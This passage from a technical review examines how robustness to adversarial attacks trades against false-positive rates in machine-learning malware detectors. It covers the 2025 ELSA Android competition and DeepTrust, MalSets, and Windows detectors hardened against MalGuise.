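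The paper doesn't settle this, because it lists FPR and FNR among its metrics but reports only F1. Malware made up 9.5% of the apps in the test period, so an F1 of 38.4% could mean that MalSets catches 26% of malware at an FPR of 1%, or half of it at an FPR of nearly 12%. If MalSets and its unconstrained version both had an FPR of 1%, their F1 scores would correspond to detection rates of about 26% and 35%. Robustness would then lower the detection rate by about nine percentage points, from a much lower starting level than in the study by Incer and colleagues. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over 30 months.

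Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attackers alter their malware and whether analysts ever label the altered apps. The unconstrained version's F1 falls to 2.3% if all malware is altered and no altered apps are used in retraining. If F1 fell in proportion to the share of altered malware, MalSets would be the better choice once attackers altered about 21% of it. When retraining includes altered apps, the unconstrained version detects many of them, and the break-even point rises to about 85%. It drops to about 54% if attackers keep adding features until the detector classifies the app as benign with such high confidence that analysts don't select it for labelling.

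The guarantee also doesn't cover features that an attacker removes or renames. MalSets reads every feature name in an app, including web addresses and the names of the app's components, which a malware author can change at will. Renaming a component removes one feature and adds another, and the score can fall if the old name supplied one of the 200 maximums. Li and colleagues left out such names for this reason, and Incer and colleagues dropped network addresses. Herzog and colleagues did not test MalSets without these features, so some of its F1 may depend on evidence that attackers could easily remove.

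## Android detectors tested under a 1% false-positive ceiling

An F1 score, such as the one Herzog and colleagues give for MalSets, can correspond to many false positive rates. The organisers of a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors capped this rate, scoring robustness only for detectors that flagged at most 1% of benign apps. The winner, DeepTrust, flagged 0.98% of benign apps and caught 78% of unaltered malware. After an attack that could change up to 100 features per app, it caught 20% of malware and the runner-up caught 5%.

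### The competition and its rules

The cybersecurity branch of the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU project, designed the tests. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues invited entries until 4 April 2025 in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. The contest took place a few days later at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*.

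Entrants could use only machine learning on static features. The rules forbade allowlists, blocklists and signatures, so the classifier had to meet the 1% ceiling without the other layers that suppress false alarms in a product.

Every detector was trained on the same 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The test set included 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to mid-2022. ELSA counted an app as benign if no engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least ten did, and excluded apps flagged by one to nine engines.

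The contest had three tracks. In the first, an attack changed the feature vectors of malicious apps directly. In the second, it altered the app files themselves. The third measured how well detectors maintained their F1 scores as apps changed over time, with no attack and no false-positive ceiling.

Detectors in the first track could use up to 1,461,078 binary features of the DREBIN type. The organisers' code measured detection after 0, 25, 50 and 100 feature changes, and the detector that caught the most malware after 100 changes won. These changes could add or remove features, so the results do not measure resistance to feature addition alone. Some feature types could only be added, but *DeepTrust*, the paper that describes the winning system, does not list them.

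The attack is a genetic algorithm, a search that improves candidate solutions by recombining the best ones:

1. It draws up many lists of changes, at first from features that occur in benign apps.
2. It applies each list to the malware's vector and records the detector's malware score.
3. It favours the lists with the lowest scores, swaps parts between them and replaces some changes at random.
4. It repeats this until the detector classifies the app as benign or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

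ELSA's rules describe an attacker who knows the model, but this search uses only the model's scores. An attacker who also used the gradient might evade the same detectors more often.

ELSA planned to hold the competition in periodic rounds, but the organisers' competition page lists only the 2025 round. None of the four contests listed in SaTML's *Competitions* for 2026 is about malware detection.

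### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

DeepTrust contains two neural networks of the same design. The researchers trained the stronger one against up to 100 feature changes, always choosing the features with the largest effect on the loss, and used each batch of apps ten times. They set the target for each app halfway between the true label and a random forest's estimate. They trained the weaker network against up to 75 changes, used each batch twice and kept the true labels.

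The training algorithm, as printed, alters both benign and malicious apps in a batch. Most of the studies above altered only malware, and Li and colleagues blamed that practice for the extra false alarms in their Android networks.

DeepTrust classifies an app in up to four steps:

1. If the strong network's malware score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags the app.
2. Otherwise, if the weak network's score is at least 0.5, it flags the app.
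3. Otherwise, it clears the app if an anomaly detector that learned from benign apps returns at least 0.5, which presumably means that the app looks normal.
4. Any app still undecided goes back to the strong network, and DeepTrust flags it if the score is at least 0.5.

An attacker therefore has to get past both networks, much like in Incer and colleagues' combined detector, though neither network here offers a guarantee. Combining detectors this way normally adds their false alarms together. On the 5,000 benign apps, the weak network alone raised 22 false alarms and the strong one 85, but DeepTrust raised 49. The higher threshold in the first step and the anomaly detector must have cancelled at least 36 of the strong network's false alarms.

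The researchers attribute DeepTrust's robustness to the difference between the two networks. Changes that fool one may not fool the other, so the attacker may have to start again.

The result may also depend on how the attack searches. When the strong network's score drops below 0.78, DeepTrust may return the weak network's score instead, which can be higher. A change that brings the malware closer to evasion can therefore raise the score, and a search that follows the score may reject it. An attacker who knew both networks could lower their scores together, but the researchers did not test that. A better attack could change the result substantially, as it did for PAD-SMA.

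### The results

The table gives FPR and detection in the first track. The first five detectors were entries. The DeepTrust researchers tested the other four themselves.

| Detector | False alarms in 5,000 | FPR | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 22 | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
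| SVM-CB | 41 | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 20 | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| DREBIN | 18 | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Weak network alone | 22 | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Strong network alone | 85 | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Boosted trees | 6 | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 20 | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |

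DREBIN here is an ordinary linear SVM, and SecSVM is a linear model that spreads its weights more evenly so that its classifications don't depend on just a few features. SVM-CB and C-PCT are designed to handle changes in software over time, so their weak resistance to attack is unsurprising.

SecSVM ranked second, but its protection was also weak in absolute terms. When Herzog and colleagues let an attacker who knew the model insert up to 100 pieces of benign code into each app, all the malware that SecSVM had detected evaded it.

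DeepTrust did much better in the second track, where the attack had to produce working apps. It caught 77.7% of altered malware, nearly the same share as without an attack. The best official entry in that track, C-PCT, caught 35.8%, and SecSVM caught 11.7%. DeepTrust was not an official entry there, but the researchers ran it on the same test.

### What robustness cost under the ceiling

SecSVM missed 24 more of the 1,250 unaltered malicious apps than DREBIN did, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, and raised four more false alarms.

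DeepTrust caught 13 more malicious apps than DREBIN, but it raised 49 false alarms to DREBIN's 18. Both were within the 1% ceiling, which allowed up to 50 false alarms but did not hold detectors to the same false-positive rate.

At DeepTrust's false-positive rate, DREBIN would detect at least the 77.3% of malware shown in the table, and about 86% by the bell-curve estimate used for other detectors. If the estimate is right, making DeepTrust robust lowered its clean detection by about eight points, although its detection rate is the highest of any entry.

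On the company network from the earlier examples, DeepTrust would raise 6,200 more false alarms than DREBIN. It would also catch 130 more malicious files if attackers altered none of them, and about 5,350 more if the attack made up to 25 changes to each.

The researchers' own experiments have the same problem of unequal FPRs. For these they lifted the ceiling and compared an ordinary network with two that had adversarial training:

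| Network | FPR | No changes | 25 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Trained on up to 75 changes | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
| Trained on up to 100 changes | 1.56% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 9.6% |

Adversarial training roughly tripled or quadrupled the number of false alarms, although the paper concludes that it does not harm performance on clean data. Neither hardened network could have entered the contest without a higher threshold. By the bell-curve estimate, the ordinary network would catch about 85% and 89% of unaltered malware at the two hardened networks' false-positive rates, four points more than the hardened networks did.

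Unequal FPRs also complicate the evidence for DeepTrust's step-by-step design. The researchers tested two ways of combining the ordinary network with the one trained on up to 75 changes. When they used the networks step by step, the pair caught 40.1% of malware after 25 changes and flagged 1.66% of benign apps. When they averaged the two scores instead, it caught 21.3% and flagged 0.52%. Another step-by-step pair, which included a different network, had an FPR of 0.56% and caught 23.4%, hardly more than the averaged pair. The different network makes this comparison imperfect, but much of the step-by-step design's apparent advantage may come from flagging more apps.

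### Whether the ceiling changed the ranking

All the entries in the published results met the ceiling, so the ceiling did not change their order. The organisers' pages do not list rejected entries. The strong network is the only detector in the first table that exceeded the ceiling, and the researchers did not submit it on its own. It was the best of the nine detectors on unaltered malware and after 25 changes, but without the ceiling it would have placed second, behind DeepTrust, because only detection after 100 changes decides the winner.

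The researchers adjusted the thresholds of their entry, DeepTrust, by hand until it met the 1% false-positive ceiling. Without the ceiling, a program that flagged every app would have won with a detection rate of 100%.

The detectors differ under the 1% ceiling in ways that would not have been visible from accuracy and F1 alone. The next table gives accuracy and F1 for four of the detectors, calculated from their errors on the 6,250 unaltered test apps, along with their precision on the company network.

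| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | FPR | Precision on the company network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 95.2% | 86.5% | 0.36% | 73% |
| DeepTrust | 94.9% | 86.0% | 0.98% | 50% |
| Strong network | 94.7% | 85.8% | 1.70% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 94.6% | 84.4% | 0.12% | 88% |

Accuracy varies by less than a percentage point across the detectors, but the number of false alarms varies by a factor of 14. The boosted trees rank last by F1, although they are the only detector in the table with an FPR near 0.1%. The third track ranked entries by F1 alone, with DREBIN at 79.3% and DeepTrust at 78.2%. Those scores don't show that DeepTrust raised nearly three times as many false alarms as DREBIN in the first track.

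### Windows detectors at three fixed rates

A stricter method is to give every detector the same target FPR and compare only detection rates. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino did this for Windows malware at targets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Their detector turns each file into an image and classifies it with a network originally trained on photographs. Each month, they train it on older labelled files and 500 newly labelled ones, then test it on the following month's malware.

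One of their attacks, MalGuise, redirects some of a program's function calls through new code that also contains instructions that do nothing. The program still works, but its image changes. The researchers used such files to harden the detector in two ways. The milder form replaced only recent malware with altered versions, and the more extensive form also replaced older malware. The table gives averages over the three false-positive rate targets and five months.

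| Training | Detection, unaltered malware | Evasion by MalGuise | Hours per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 70.3% | 12.9% | 0.24 |
| Recent malware altered | 70.0% | 5.1% | 0.76 |
| Recent and older malware altered | 31.3% | 3.2% | 18.4 |

Li, Akil and Bertino describe the detection loss from the more damaging form of robust training as 32% to 44%. These are percentage points, because the average detection rate fell by 39 points, which is 55% of its original value. On the company network, a detector trained this way would miss about 4,900 more unaltered malicious files than the unhardened detector.

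The researchers think that the older altered files misled the network. MalGuise tailors its changes to each program, so the altered files resembled neither ordinary old malware nor the new malware in the test.

The evasion rates cover only malware that all nine detectors caught before the attack, between 54 and 541 files for each month and FPR target. If the same rates held for all the malware each detector catches, the unhardened detector would catch about 61% of altered malware, the mild form 66% and the strong form 30%. The strong form would be worse than no hardening even if attackers altered every file. Its evasion rate looks good partly because it excludes malware that the detector misses even when unaltered.

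A second attack changed the image's pixels directly, whether or not a working program could produce the resulting image. Training against small pixel changes lowered clean detection by 1 to 4 points, and training against changes four times as large lowered it by 10 to 13 points. As with the PDF guarantees, resisting larger changes reduced performance more.

None of these losses carries over directly to binary-feature detectors, because pixels can take many values and the attacks change existing content as well as adding to it. The FPRs are also less certain than the fixed targets make them appear, because the researchers set thresholds on one group of benign files and do not report the FPR on the benign files they set aside for the later months.

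### What a 1% ceiling leaves untested

A ceiling of 0.1%, the highest rate that Nguyen's operators would accept, would allow five false alarms on the competition's benign test set. At their published thresholds, all nine detectors in the first table would exceed that limit, the boosted trees by only one false alarm. DeepTrust raised almost ten times as many false alarms as the limit would allow.

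A higher threshold would lower detection both before and after an attack, but the researchers give no results at lower FPRs. If the bell-curve estimate still held at an FPR of 0.1%, DeepTrust would catch about half of unaltered malware. Reaching that FPR would also require changing more than one threshold. If a developer raised only the final one from 0.5 to 0.9, DeepTrust would clear an app that the strong network scored at 0.8, without using the weak network.

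A low false-positive ceiling can also be unworkable when labels are scarce. Li, Akil and Bertino chose 500 new labels a month because with fewer, the threshold needed for a low false-positive rate came so close to the maximum score that the detector became unusable.

The competition's test set is too small to check a limit of 0.1%. Checking even a 1% limit would take 10,000 benign apps by Nguyen and colleagues' rule of thumb. DeepTrust's 49 false alarms are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 0.7% to 1.3%, so the detector may exceed the 1% ceiling on other apps from the same source.

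Entrants also had the benign test apps in advance and could check their own FPR before submitting. The DeepTrust researchers do not say which apps they used to set their final thresholds. If they used the test apps, the FPR on new benign apps would probably be higher.

ELSA left out apps that only a few engines had flagged, so the test, like the 2018 Windows study, probably lacked many of the benign apps most likely to cause false positives.
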